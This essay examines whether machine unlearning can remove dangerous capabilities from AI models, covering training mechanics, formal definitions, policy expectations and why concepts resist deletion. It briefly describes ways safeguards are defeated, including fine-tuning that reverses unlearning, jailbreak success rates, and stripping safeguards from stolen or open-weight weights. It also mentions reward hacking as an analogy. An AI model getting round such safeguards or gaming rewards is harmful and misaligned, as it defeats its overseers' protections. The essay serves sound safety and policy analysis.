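# Can Unlearning Remove Dangerous Capabilities from AI Models? What Policymakers Expect, and Why Concepts Are Harder to Delete than Facts

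## What a model stores and what it means to unlearn

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for making a trained AI model lose chosen knowledge or abilities without retraining it from scratch. Computer scientists developed it for privacy, because a company that deletes a customer's data may still be running a model that learned from them. More recently, it has attracted people worried about misuse. General-purpose models learn from enormous collections of text, some of which bears on how to make a pathogen more dangerous or break into a computer network. If developers could delete that knowledge and leave the rest alone, they could release a model that still helps biology students without being useful to a bioterrorist. How realistic this is depends first on how a model stores what it has learned, which is very different from how a disk stores a file.

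### Weights

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Text goes in, and out comes a probability for each word (strictly, each token, a word or piece of a word) that might follow. The weights start at random values, so the first predictions are gibberish. Training improves them in small steps. In the outline that Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, give, the training program draws an example from the dataset, compares the model's prediction with the right answer and computes a loss, a number that is large when the prediction is bad. For each weight it then works out the gradient, which is how steeply the loss rises as that weight grows, and applies a correction:

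new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small constant, so each correction makes the right answer only slightly more probable. After a great many corrections, the predictions are good.

Suppose one of the training examples is the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567", an illustration from *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024). When the program reaches it, a huge number of weights shift by tiny amounts, making those digits a little more likely to follow those words. The same weights also shift in response to recipes, court rulings and other people's phone numbers, and each weight's final value is the sum of all these shifts. The phone number therefore has no single location in the model, unlike a row in a database, which a clerk can find and delete without changing the other rows.

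Subtracting the shift that Susan's sentence caused would not remove its effect, because every later correction started from weights that the sentence had already moved. Its effect is mixed into everything the model learned next. Bourtoule and colleagues add that nobody has a practical way to measure one example's effect on the weights of a deep neural network. Chance also plays a large part, because the program shuffles the examples and many different settings of the weights fit the same data about equally well. A developer who had saved a copy of the weights just before Susan's sentence could go back to it, but would lose everything the model learned afterwards.

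Developers can also train a model further after its initial training, which is called fine-tuning. They start from the finished weights and run the same kind of correction on a smaller, chosen dataset, for instance to make the model follow instructions or write better code. This costs far less than starting from random values, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques of this sort, which developers apply after the initial training. Many unlearning methods are a form of fine-tuning.

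Outsiders can fine-tune a model too, if they have its weights. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of such models, points out that nobody can recall them after release and that users can get round the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can place a filter between the model and the public, but anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave the filter out. Any lasting protection for open-weight models therefore has to be in the weights themselves, which is much of the appeal of unlearning.

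### From search results to neural networks

In 2014 the European Union's highest court recognised a "right to be forgotten", which let people ask a search engine to drop certain links that appeared under their names. Google had removed 171,183 links by October of that year, according to *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, the 2015 paper by Cao and Yang that gave the field its name. The paper points out that deleting raw data does not remove what a system has already computed from it. Removing this matters for more than privacy. If an attacker slips false samples into the training data of a malware detector, the detector needs to lose what it learned from them. The paper also gives a milder example, in which a friend borrowed a laptop from a member of Cao and Yang's laboratory and searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!". The owner kept getting news about the show on his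 phone, even after he had deleted the search.

They solved this by rewriting the learning algorithm so that it used the data only through a small number of sums. To forget an item, the system subtracts that item's contribution from each sum and recomputes the model. For one malware detector, retraining took over a day, while subtraction took less than a second. This is nearly the same as deleting a row from a database, and it works for algorithms that need only totals fixed in advance. Deep neural networks don't learn this way, because each correction during training depends on all the earlier ones.

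The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018 and includes a right to erasure, gave researchers a stronger legal motive, although lawyers still dispute whether that right covers trained models as well as their training data. After models that generate text and images appeared, the term "unlearning" was also applied to protecting copyright and keeping dangerous knowledge from users. Bogen and colleagues counted 810 papers on unlearning on a large preprint server by early December 2024, 428 of them from that year. Of the 790 that had appeared since 2016, only 106 mentioned the regulation or the right to be forgotten in their abstracts. That is a lower bound on the number of papers with a privacy motive, but it is consistent with the field having taken on other purposes.

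### The retraining reference

The original goal has an exact statement. Let D be the training dataset, F the forget set (the examples whose influence should go) and D ∖ F everything else in D. The original definition requires that

Unlearn(Train(D), F) ~ Train(D ∖ F)

where ~ means "has the same probability distribution as". On the left is a model that learned from everything and then went through unlearning. On the right is a model that never saw F. The formula compares distributions because training involves chance: two runs on the same data yield two different models, so there is no single correct set of weights to aim at. What the formula demands is that nobody who examines the result could tell, better than by guessing, which of the two histories it had.

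When the two distributions are identical, the unlearning is called exact. Retraining from scratch on D ∖ F achieves this, and Bourtoule and colleagues developed a method called SISA that achieves it with less computation. The developer splits the data into shards, trains a small model on each and lets the models vote on every answer. Susan's sentence can then affect only one small model, so only that one needs retraining. The developer also feeds in each shard slice by slice and saves the weights before every new slice, so retraining can start from the last copy that predates her sentence. With S shards and R slices, this can reduce retraining for a single request by at most a factor of (R + 1)S/2, or 510 for the 20 shards and 50 slices in their experiments. Actual reductions were much smaller because several requests together hit several shards. Retraining fell by a factor of 4.63 for eight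 requests on a simple dataset of shopping records, and by a factor of 1.36 for 39 requests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet also fell by 19.45 percentage points because each small model had seen so little data. Starting the small models from one that had already learned from other data reduced this loss to about two points. A developer has to adopt SISA before training begins, so it cannot be used on a large language model that already exists.

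Approximate unlearning relaxes the formula. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the general version: choose a measure of distance between distributions and a tolerance τ, and require the distance between the two sides to be at most τ. A common choice borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much one person's data can affect a published result. For every set S of possible models it requires

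P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model in S) + δ

and the same with the two models exchanged. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, no property of the model can be more than about 11 percent likelier under one history than under the other. Proofs of this kind exist mostly for simpler systems such as classifiers. The methods that researchers apply to language models seldom come with any.

All this effort is meant to avoid the cost of retraining. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of its released models, a tenth of what it spent on computing for research and development. Epoch AI had earlier forecast that the largest single runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A developer could collect deletion requests and retrain once per batch, but it would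 still have to discard a finished model and pay for a new one each time. It would also have to find every copy of the unwanted material in the dataset, which is hard at this scale.

### Removal and suppression

For a model that classifies photographs, unlearning is almost entirely about the influence of the training data. A model that writes can produce an unlimited range of outputs, and people who want it to "forget" something are usually concerned with those outputs. The word "unlearning" has therefore come to cover two goals. Removal means ending the influence of chosen training data on a model's weights. Suppression means making a model, or the system around it, less likely to output chosen content, whether or not the weights still encode that content.

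Removal does not guarantee suppression, because a model may still produce text that was deleted from its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained language models of up to 2.8 billion weights and looked for 50-token passages that a model had memorised, meaning that it could produce the last 25 tokens exactly when given the first 25. They then deleted every exact occurrence of those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40 percent of the passages word for word. Some of these passages had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, some survived in shorter fragments, and others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen that particular text. A broader filter, which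 also deleted partial matches, reduced the figure to about 1 percent. The value of retraining as a reference therefore depends on the choice of F, since a developer can satisfy the formula exactly and still have a model that produces the text.

Suppressing information without removing it is easier. Suppose a chatbot's model has memorised Susan's phone number, and the company adds a filter that blanks out 555-123-4567 wherever it appears. Users no longer see the number, but the model's weights are unchanged. The filter must also contain a copy of the number to recognise it, so the company now holds Susan's data in one more place. The filter largely resolves her complaint if she was worried about strangers getting her number from the chatbot, but not if she objected to the company using her data.

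Some methods fall between these clear cases. They alter the weights in order to change the outputs, and they look like removal because the model really is different afterwards. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a review that sorts methods by their intention, discusses findings that many techniques meant as removal behave like suppression in practice. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of security uses, accordingly places a middle level between silence and true forgetting, where the knowledge is weaker but still in the model.

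### The dispute over the word

Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for the goal in the formula, with a precisely specified F and a retrained model as the standard of comparison. They would give refusal training, filters and the editing of facts their own names. They point out that a request to forget Stephen King could refer to his biography, his novels or the films that others made from them. A dataset can't settle which of these is meant, so someone has to choose, and that choice is a policy about what the model may say.

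Their stronger argument is that many tests give weak evidence of unlearning. These tests count a model as having forgotten when it fails to give the reference answer, so a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score. A model that had never seen F might still answer some of the questions partly right, from other sources or by inference, and would score worse. Such tests can also miss the most important effects of the training data. Suppose a company trains a model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions from a rival's model, and must later unlearn them. If the model can no longer recite those solutions but keeps the mathematical skill it gained from them, the data still influences it.

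The case for the wider use is that it fits what people need. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, count both the influence of data and the capabilities of the model as targets of unlearning, and consider capabilities the more practical target for safety. Their example is an experiment that aimed to stop a model from generating Harry Potter content, whether it had learned it from the books, blog posts or news articles. In cases like this, nobody can list the relevant training examples. Researchers usually write or collect texts about the target to use as the forget set, as *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes, and the target can be as abstract as a bias or a capability.

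Researchers still use "unlearning" in different senses. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for unlearning methods, counts unlearning as successful if the model's answer to a "forget" prompt differs substantially from the undesirable one. A model retrained without F could fail that test if other documents teach the same answer. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (November 2026) states the retraining formula but then defines its forget set as the model's knowledge about certain entities, which is not a subset of any dataset.

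Yoon and colleagues are right that a low score on forbidden questions does not show that the influence of any data has gone. But their definition is of limited help with weapons. If a model can work out a dangerous procedure from ordinary chemistry texts in D ∖ F, a model that meets the formula exactly will keep that ability, and by their standard it should. As a compromise, they accept "unlearning" as the general term, provided that authors say which goal they mean and test for it. How much anyone can expect from unlearning also depends on the goal. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), whose definition in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* covers both suppression and removal, judge privacy to be the most viable application because it involves removing specific, identifiable data points. They are much more doubtful about controlling capabilities.

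## What policymakers expect unlearning to do

People writing about AI policy nevertheless usually think of unlearning as a way to control capabilities. Bogen and colleagues find hopes in research papers, policy briefs and media reports that unlearning will serve as a safety measure, among other uses, for both open and closed models. Among official and semi-official documents, advisory reports mention unlearning by name, usually with warnings, while European law mostly sets out the result a developer must achieve and leaves the method open.

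### The international safety reports

After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments backed a series of scientific reports on general-purpose AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the work, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to an advisory panel. The reports make no policy recommendations. They are meant to show policymakers what the evidence supports, so their wording matters.

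The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (May 2024) discusses unlearning in one paragraph, under the heading "Removing hazardous capabilities". It says that unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities", such as those that could help malicious users with explosives, biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks. It then describes a demanding ideal, in which the model cannot show the unwanted behaviour even when someone attacks it to extract the knowledge, puts it in an unfamiliar situation such as a conversation in a foreign language, or fine-tunes it a little. Only the last sentence adds that unlearning methods often fail to do this robustly and may damage knowledge the developer wants to keep.

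Elsewhere, the interim report gives a reason to expect such failures. Developers fine-tune models on very little human feedback compared with the trillions of data points used in initial training, so fine-tuning may not fully remove harmful knowledge the model picked up earlier. The passage is about training models to behave well, but the same concern applies to deleting knowledge with a short run of fine-tuning.

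By November 2025 the emphasis had moved to open-weight models. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes unlearning techniques as ones that "aim to make models resistant to harmful modification". The interim report had treated resistance to fine-tuning as one condition of success, but the update treats it as the whole purpose. It adds that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse these techniques. The update suggests that filtering harmful topics out of the training data may work better, and it calls technical safeguards for open-weight models "immature" overall. It also treats changes to a model's internal representation of a concept, such as "violence", as a separate line of research, whereas the interim report had counted editing a model's inner workings as a form of unlearning.

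In a table of safeguards in the full report of February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe unlearning algorithms as "meant to actively suppress harmful capabilities", and give knowledge of biohazards as the example. The next sentence calls the algorithms a targeted way of "removing" those capabilities, and the main text speaks of fine-tuning models "to lack" them. The writers seem to use the words interchangeably, so the change from "remove" to "suppress" should not be read as a deliberate retreat, although the difference matters a great deal once outsiders have the weights. They say unlearning can make models "substantially safer", but that it also prevents some good uses of the lost capabilities. They are less hopeful about tamper-resistant open-weight models, which developers have so far found hard to make robust.

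### An industry body and a think tank

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include leading AI developers. Its report *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) sorts safeguards into five families. Unlearning belongs to "capability limitation", which aims to prevent a model from having harmful knowledge or abilities. The other four families are training the model to refuse harmful requests, detecting misuse, controlling who has access, and helping outsiders defend themselves.

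The executive summary calls all five families "common" and lists unlearning beside data filtering, but the body of the report puts unlearning under "Exploratory Methods". The Forum presents it there as a more precise alternative to full retraining, but warns that a small dataset and modest effort may restore what a model has lost. It adds that developers currently rely more on safeguards that work after deployment, because they can implement and assess these more reliably. A legislative aide who read only the summary could easily conclude that companies routinely delete dangerous knowledge.

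*Beyond the Binary*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, is more enthusiastic, calling unlearning "an important frontier" that could "selectively erase high-risk behaviours or knowledge" while preserving useful capabilities. The think tank wants developers to release models in tiers, with more openness for models they have shown to be safe. Unlearning fits this plan because a developer could use it to make a model safer and then release the model more widely. But the think tank also calls the technique early-stage and asks whether it can work at scale and withstand adversarial retraining. It proposes that developers, public funders and philanthropists pay for more research, but does not ask legislators to require unlearning.

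### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act has separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as some used in medicine, and for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those models that pose "systemic risk". Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, searched the Act for duties that unlearning could help a provider meet. They count only methods that change a model's weights as unlearning, which excludes output filters.

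| Article | What the provider must do | How unlearning might help |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (high-risk systems) | Eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible, and keep the remaining risk acceptable | Reduce bad medical advice or discriminatory answers |
| 15 (high-risk systems) | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy and cybersecurity | Take out the influence of mislabelled or poisoned examples, or of memorised secrets |
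| 53 (all general-purpose models) | Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Make the model less likely to reproduce protected works |
| 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Mitigate systemic risk and ensure adequate cybersecurity | Reduce knowledge useful for cyberattacks or weapons |

All of these duties describe results. Marino and colleagues ask lawmakers to endorse unlearning explicitly as a means of compliance, which suggests that the Act doesn't already do so. They also find duties that unlearning probably can't satisfy. They assume that if a company trains on a work whose owner had opted out, the breach happens during training, so unlearning could only prevent further breaches in the model's outputs. The Act's data quality rules apply to the dataset, and in their reading no later change to the model cures a violation. Unlearning also can't correct a bias that comes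 from missing data, because it only removes information.

Article 55 contains the duty that matters most for weapons. To help providers meet it, the EU published a Code of Practice in July 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Code is voluntary, and companies may show compliance in other ways. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026, but models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

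The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, centres on acceptable risk. Under Measure 4.2, a company that signs the Code may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Measure 5.1 gives eight examples of safety mitigations, and unlearning is not among them. The first is filtering the training data, though the Code illustrates this with data that might teach a model to give misleading accounts of its reasoning, not with papers on virology. The list also includes filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse, and giving access in stages, which can mean not publishing the weights at first.

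A developer could still rely on unlearning. It might count as a change to the model's behaviour, which is also on the list, or as one of the "other emerging safety mitigations" at the end. But any mitigation has to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", given how the developer releases the model, and the Code's first example of such pressure is a fine-tuning attack. For open-weight models, unlearning has looked weakest against these attacks.

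Each signatory must also give the EU's AI Office a report that describes every safety mitigation, explains how it meets Measure 5.1 and states its limitations. The report must compare the risks when the mitigations are in place with the risks when testers have done their best to bring out everything the model can do. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, the signatory must leave a safety margin in case someone gets round the mitigations. Reporting that a model now does badly on a list of forbidden questions would hardly be enough to meet these requirements.

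Federal rules in the United States have been less settled. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set safety standards and reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. When *Beyond the Binary* appeared that July, federal guidance consisted of a voluntary risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and no enforceable federal framework specifically covered open-weight models.

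Thus it is mainly advisory reports that explicitly hope for unlearning to work. The European rules neither require it nor depend on it. This is sensible, because a legislator who demands acceptable risk does not have to predict which techniques will work. But somebody still has to decide whether a particular model's risk is acceptable, and if the developer relies on unlearning to show that it is, that person needs to know what the unlearning has achieved.

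### Four expectations

In these documents four expectations run together:

- the knowledge leaves the model's weights;
- the model cannot produce it;
- it stays gone when someone modifies the model;
- everything else the model can do is unharmed.

A method can meet one of these and fail another, and each appeals to a lawmaker for its own reasons.

Words like "remove" and "erase" suggest that the knowledge leaves the weights. The appeal is that nobody would then have to trust the company's filters or the user's intentions. Removal would also help with closed models, whose weights can leak. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues note that a thief could strip the safeguards from a stolen model and would face none of the commercial or legal pressure that restrains its developer. No theft of this kind had been publicly confirmed by December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data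 centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

No inspector can confirm that knowledge has gone by examining a model's weights. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* describes methods for assessing a model's internal representations as imprecise. Bogen and colleagues raise the more basic objection that removal works on separate pieces of training data, so it cannot target a pattern the model has learned across many documents, such as how to synthesise a toxic molecule.

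A model's outputs are closer to the harm than its weights, which endanger nobody until someone gets something useful out of them. Outputs are also easier to test, because a regulator can ask questions and mark the answers. For a closed model, a company can limit what the model produces without unlearning, by training it to refuse and by filtering its outputs, but attackers keep getting past such defences. The 2026 report mentions a crowd-sourced project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues put the success rate of one type of attack, in which a specially designed input gets round the safeguards, at about half when the attacker has ten tries. These failures give lawmakers a reason to prefer a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge altogether.

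But "cannot produce" is a much stronger claim than "did not produce when we asked", because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, languages and tricks. The Frontier Model Forum also points out that users can supply missing knowledge themselves by putting it in the context window, the text a model can draw on while it answers. Someone could paste in a textbook chapter and ask for help applying it. Deleting the chapter's contents from the weights would not prevent this, so even perfect unlearning protects only against people who don't already have the material.

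The hope that knowledge stays gone when someone modifies the model matters most for open-weight models. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can correct it, restrict it or switch it off. The EU's Code lists withdrawing or recalling a model among the steps a company may have to take, but this is little use once other people have copies of the weights. Licences don't help much either. *Beyond the Binary* gives the example of Meta's open-weight models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

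Lawmakers therefore seem to face a choice between allowing a release, with its risks, and preventing it, which would sacrifice its benefits. Organisations that cannot afford to train a leading model can adapt an open-weight one, for instance to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and run it on their own machines without sending private data to anyone. Restricting one company may also achieve little if another publishes a comparable model. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 carried a potentially high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction. That July, *Beyond the Binary* reported that DeepSeek's open-weight R1 did better than Opus 4 on general capability tests. These tests did not measure weapons knowledge, so the comparison is loose, but it illustrates why one developer's caution may have little effect.

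Unlearning seems to offer a way to publish a model's weights without its dangerous capabilities. However, Proud and Fram (2026) observe in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* that no change to the weights can make recovery impossible, because an attacker with enough computing power can train a model from scratch. The realistic aim is to make recovery as expensive as possible. "Stays gone" then has to mean that bringing the capability back would cost at least a certain amount, and someone has to choose that amount.

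Policymakers' remaining expectation is that unlearning will leave the model's other knowledge and abilities intact. This makes the other three expectations politically acceptable, because a lawmaker would not have to weigh security against medical research if a model could lose only its knowledge of weapons. The Frontier Model Forum explains that this is hard because material on biological sequences and pathogens helps a model assist with vaccines, and the same capability might help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. Much knowledge of computer security is also useful to both defenders and attackers. Unlearning may also harm safety itself. Barez and colleagues warn that it can make a model less robust, and that performance losses can add up when a developer combines several safety techniques.

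The last three expectations can be written as a test, and Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, have done so. Let θ be the weights after unlearning. Leaving aside a term for numerical rounding, they require that

loss of retained abilities(θ) ≤ ε

and

max over attacks a and question formats f of score_f(a(θ)) ≤ τ

The first line limits the collateral damage to ε. In the second, a(θ) is the model after an attacker has modified it, for example by fine-tuning. Score_f is how well the modified model performs on the unwanted task when testers pose it in format f, such as an open question or multiple choice. The maximum covers every attack within a budget B, so even the most effective one must leave the score at or below τ.

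Three values must be chosen here: ε, τ and B. In experiments on deleting a model's ability to program in Perl, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill, Proud and Fram allowed the success rate in each of two other programming languages to fall by less than ten percentage points. In one set of runs, they aimed to remove about half of the model's success in Perl. That target is reasonable for comparing methods, but few legislators would accept a model that kept half of its ability to help with a bioweapon. Even so, none of the methods they tested could delete an ability selectively, withstand attack and leave neighbouring skills intact. They conclude that unlearning a finished model is not currently enough, by itself, to make the safety case for an open-weight release.

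Policy documents don't specify these numbers. The interim report uses the phrase "small amounts of fine-tuning" and the Code uses "sufficiently robust", and a developer and a regulator could interpret either phrase very differently. B is perhaps the hardest to set, because a hobbyist and a government laboratory have very different budgets.

A model passes the test if no attack within budget B can bring the capability back, even if traces of the knowledge remain in the weights. That might not be good enough for Susan, but it probably is for a lawmaker worried about weapons, provided that B is at least as large as the budget of the attackers who matter.

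## Facts, inferences, concepts and skills as things to delete

Someone has to specify what a model should unlearn before anyone can decide how well the unlearning must withstand attack. "Susan's phone number" is a clear target, but a developer asked to remove "knowledge useful for making bioweapons" would have trouble knowing where to stop. In the December 2024 version of their paper, Bogen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of target for unlearning: observed information, latent information and higher-order concepts. Most of what policymakers want to delete is of the third kind, but the original methods were designed for the first.

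### Three definitions

Observed information is the data that the training program explicitly presents to the model and uses to correct its weights. Examples include the sentence that gives Susan's phone number, the digits 555-123-4567 by themselves, and the set of all training examples that mention her. Anyone with the dataset can search it for these things. The retraining formula applies directly only to targets of this kind, because F must be part of D.

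Even so, deciding what belongs in F can take some judgement. If Susan asks a company to delete pictures of her from an image generator's training data, the company has to decide whether to include family photos that show other people, or street scenes in which she is in the background. Facts also differ in how hard they are to delete once a model has learned them. Ai2, a non-profit AI research institute, describes an experiment by Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach on its Olmo-7B model, whose training data anyone can inspect. The more often a fact had appeared in that data, the harder it was to erase. Susan's phone number and the Colosseum's being in Italy are both single facts, but the second presumably appears on thousands of web pages, so it should be harder to delete.

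Latent information is information that no training example states but that the model can derive from what it learned. Suppose one document says that Carlos is going to Susan's house for a birthday party this Thursday, and another says that Susan lives in Philadelphia. A model trained on both may be able to work out that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, but a developer searching the dataset wouldn't find that statement. The developer could delete either document, but each contains information that might be fine to keep. The inference may also be false, since Carlos might be joining the party by video call. Bogen and colleagues count it as latent information either way, because even a wrong guess about somebody can violate their privacy.

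They give a more serious example. A company retrains a model from scratch without any of one patient's data, but the dataset still includes people similar to her. A user types in her address and some demographic details. The model combines these with patterns it learned from the similar people's data and produces a sensitive guess about her health. Although the company has met the original definition of unlearning exactly, the patient is hardly better off.

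Higher-order concepts are combinations of observed and latent information that appear in the model as "complex and coherent abstractions, knowledge, capabilities, or skills". The paper's examples range from Spiderman, Marie Curie and basketball to justice, Cubism, gravity and the ability to reason mathematically.

Spiderman is a fairly compact concept, because many training images clearly show him and many texts use his name. But a model that learns about him also connects him with human bodies, masks, spiders and other superheroes, and it can draw him in poses that no training image contains. Gravity is far more diffuse. Even if a developer deleted Newton's formula and every physics lesson from the training data, the model would still learn from novels, accident reports and recipes that things fall when people drop them. No search term would find all of these passages, and deleting them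 would destroy much of the dataset.

The ability to write code is different again, because it is a skill. Each program in the training data is observed information, but the skill is writing programs that aren't in the data, so deleting a particular program would barely affect it. Coding is a better-defined target than Spiderman in that a computer can check whether a program runs and gives the right output. This is why Proud and Fram could express the loss of a model's Perl ability as a fall in its success rate. No such check exists for whether a man in a red and blue suit is Spiderman. The skills that a regulator would most like to delete are harder to check than coding but easier than Spiderman, since a weapon design either works or doesn't, but nobody can safely test one by building it.

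Bogen and colleagues concede that their definition of a higher-order concept is "somewhat arbitrary". They describe a spectrum of latent information, from simple deductions like the one about Carlos to the complex patterns that people call capabilities, and they don't say where on it concepts begin. The line between observed and latent information isn't very sharp either. If one document contains the first half of Susan's phone number and another contains the second half, the whole number is latent, but a stranger who gets it from the model can still call her. A model that never saw her number might even produce it by chance, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

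It would therefore be unwise to write a law that assumes every target fits neatly into one of these categories. The spectrum still matters, though, because it reflects how completely a person can write down what the model should lose.

### The specification argument

An algorithm can only delete what somebody has specified, which may be a forget set or a list of questions the model should no longer be able to answer. For a fact like Susan's number, a developer can make the specification nearly complete by writing down the sentence, thinking of a few ways to rephrase it and searching for documents that contain the digits. No list of examples can be complete for a concept, because the concept also covers examples nobody has produced yet. Bogen and colleagues see no obvious or appropriate way to turn such open-ended aims into tasks an algorithm can carry out.

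Let C be the set of training examples that an ideal judge would connect with the concept. The developer has to guess at C, and puts together a set F based on that guess. F is under-inclusive if it leaves out part of C and over-inclusive if it contains material from outside C, and it can easily be both.

A developer who wants an image generator without Spiderman might delete every copyrighted picture of him, but photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween would remain. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, the human form and the colours red and blue would probably work, but it would make the model much less useful. The developer could stop at many points between these extremes, and the word "Spiderman" does not determine which is correct.

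The image generator CommonCanvas is a real case of under-inclusion. Its developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse a work, so its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. The data did include personal photographs taken in places like Disney World, and the model can still generate pictures that resemble Mickey Mouse when prompted with his name. This is a single example about one of the most photographed characters in the world, and an obscure character might well have disappeared. But it is a good test of the principle, because the forbidden images were left out of training from the start, rather than removed afterwards by an imperfect unlearning method.

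Copyright law doesn't provide the missing boundary. American courts use subjective tests to decide whether a copy is "substantially similar" to the protected work, and they may allow a parody that uses the same character. Anyone defining a perfect F for Spiderman would have to predict these judgments, some of which depend on what a user later does with the picture.

The argument is more worrying when the concept is dangerous. Bogen and colleagues point out that someone can derive the formulas of toxic molecules from the information in a high school chemistry curriculum. Suppose a developer lists such molecules and deletes every document that mentions them. This F is under-inclusive, because the list will have gaps and a capable model might derive some of the formulas from what remains. To prevent that, the developer could delete the chemistry curriculum as well, but then F is far too over-inclusive,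 and the model can't help high school students with their chemistry homework.

An ideal judge could look at one picture at a time and say whether Spiderman was in it, but the same judge would find each chemistry lesson harmless on its own, because the danger comes from combining them. So a set of dangerous documents like C may not exist, even for an ideal judge to find. There may only be a large number of ordinary documents from which a model can work out something dangerous.

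How often this happens is unclear. Bogen and colleagues describe a possibility and do not report an experiment in which a model went from school chemistry to a poison. They add that knowing a molecule's formula isn't enough to make it. They also accept that developers may be able to remove some material with obvious potential for harm, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. A forget set with gaps can still be worth using if it contains the items an attacker would find hardest to replace.

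The argument also overlooks that an unlearning method might generalise from examples, as people do when they learn the word "dog" and as models do when they learn to classify photographs. A few hundred well-chosen texts about a topic could then affect the model's knowledge of the rest of it, and many unlearning methods for language models depend on this. So a concept can be a target, but what gets deleted depends on how the model happens to associate things, which may not match what the developer intended. If it closely associates the engineering of viruses with vaccines, unlearning examples about one may damage its knowledge of the other. The developer can look for such mistakes only by testing more examples, which are also an incomplete list.

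Barez and colleagues therefore expect people to specify unlearning targets by trial and error. They compare this to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding it for good results. Such systems often find unexpected ways to earn the reward without doing what the developers wanted, so the developers have to correct the reward and train again. Similarly, someone who has specified a harmful capability will keep discovering new forms it can take. But the developer of an open-weight model has to get the specification right the first time.

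### Whether the dangerous part is separate

Specifying the target would be easier if dangerous knowledge were a distinct part of biology, chemistry or computer security, because a developer could look for its boundaries instead of inventing them. The main dispute about dual-use knowledge is whether such a distinct part exists.

Barez and colleagues rank unlearning targets by difficulty. The effect of particular training examples is the easiest to remove. General knowledge gathered from many documents is harder, and knowledge whose safety depends on context is harder still. Capabilities are the hardest, because they arise from several basic abilities working together, as when a model combines language understanding with reasoning to solve a complicated problem. At each step, what the model can do is harder to trace back to particular examples.

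Dual-use knowledge is on the third step. One reader can use a detailed account of a flaw in a program to fix the flaw, and another can use it to break in. Both need the same information, so there is no separate dangerous part to delete. Deleting the account may even make the model less safe to use, because a model that doesn't understand a type of security flaw may be unable to avoid it when it writes code.

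This argument extends to almost every capability. Knowing which medicines are dangerous together helps both doctors and poisoners. A counsellor who can comfort someone in a crisis understands the weaknesses that a manipulator exploits. Even the ability to follow instructions accurately makes a model more useful to criminals. But if instruction-following and the design of viruses are both dual-use, the term is no longer useful to a regulator. The regulator needs to consider how much a capability helps attackers and how much everyone else would miss it, and the answers are surely different for instruction-following and the design of viruses.

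Another objection is that a dangerous capability may lie in the model and its user together rather than in the model alone. Bogen and colleagues imagine a person who has a recipe for a toxic molecule but needs the model to explain the difficult steps. In another version, the person is missing one detail, such as a single chemical reaction, that would be innocuous to anyone else. Once the model supplies it, the person can make the molecule. Deleting the recipe from the model's weights would have made no difference in either case.

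Company safety policies take account of this. In the version that Bogen and colleagues quote, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classes a model as high risk if it gives enough help for "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. This standard depends on what a certain kind of person could do with the model. For a different person, the material to delete would also differ, because the closer a user is to succeeding, the more ordinary the missing knowledge or skill is likely to be. Deleting some specialised procedures might be enough to stop a complete beginner, while stopping a trained chemist might require deleting a good deal of chemistry.

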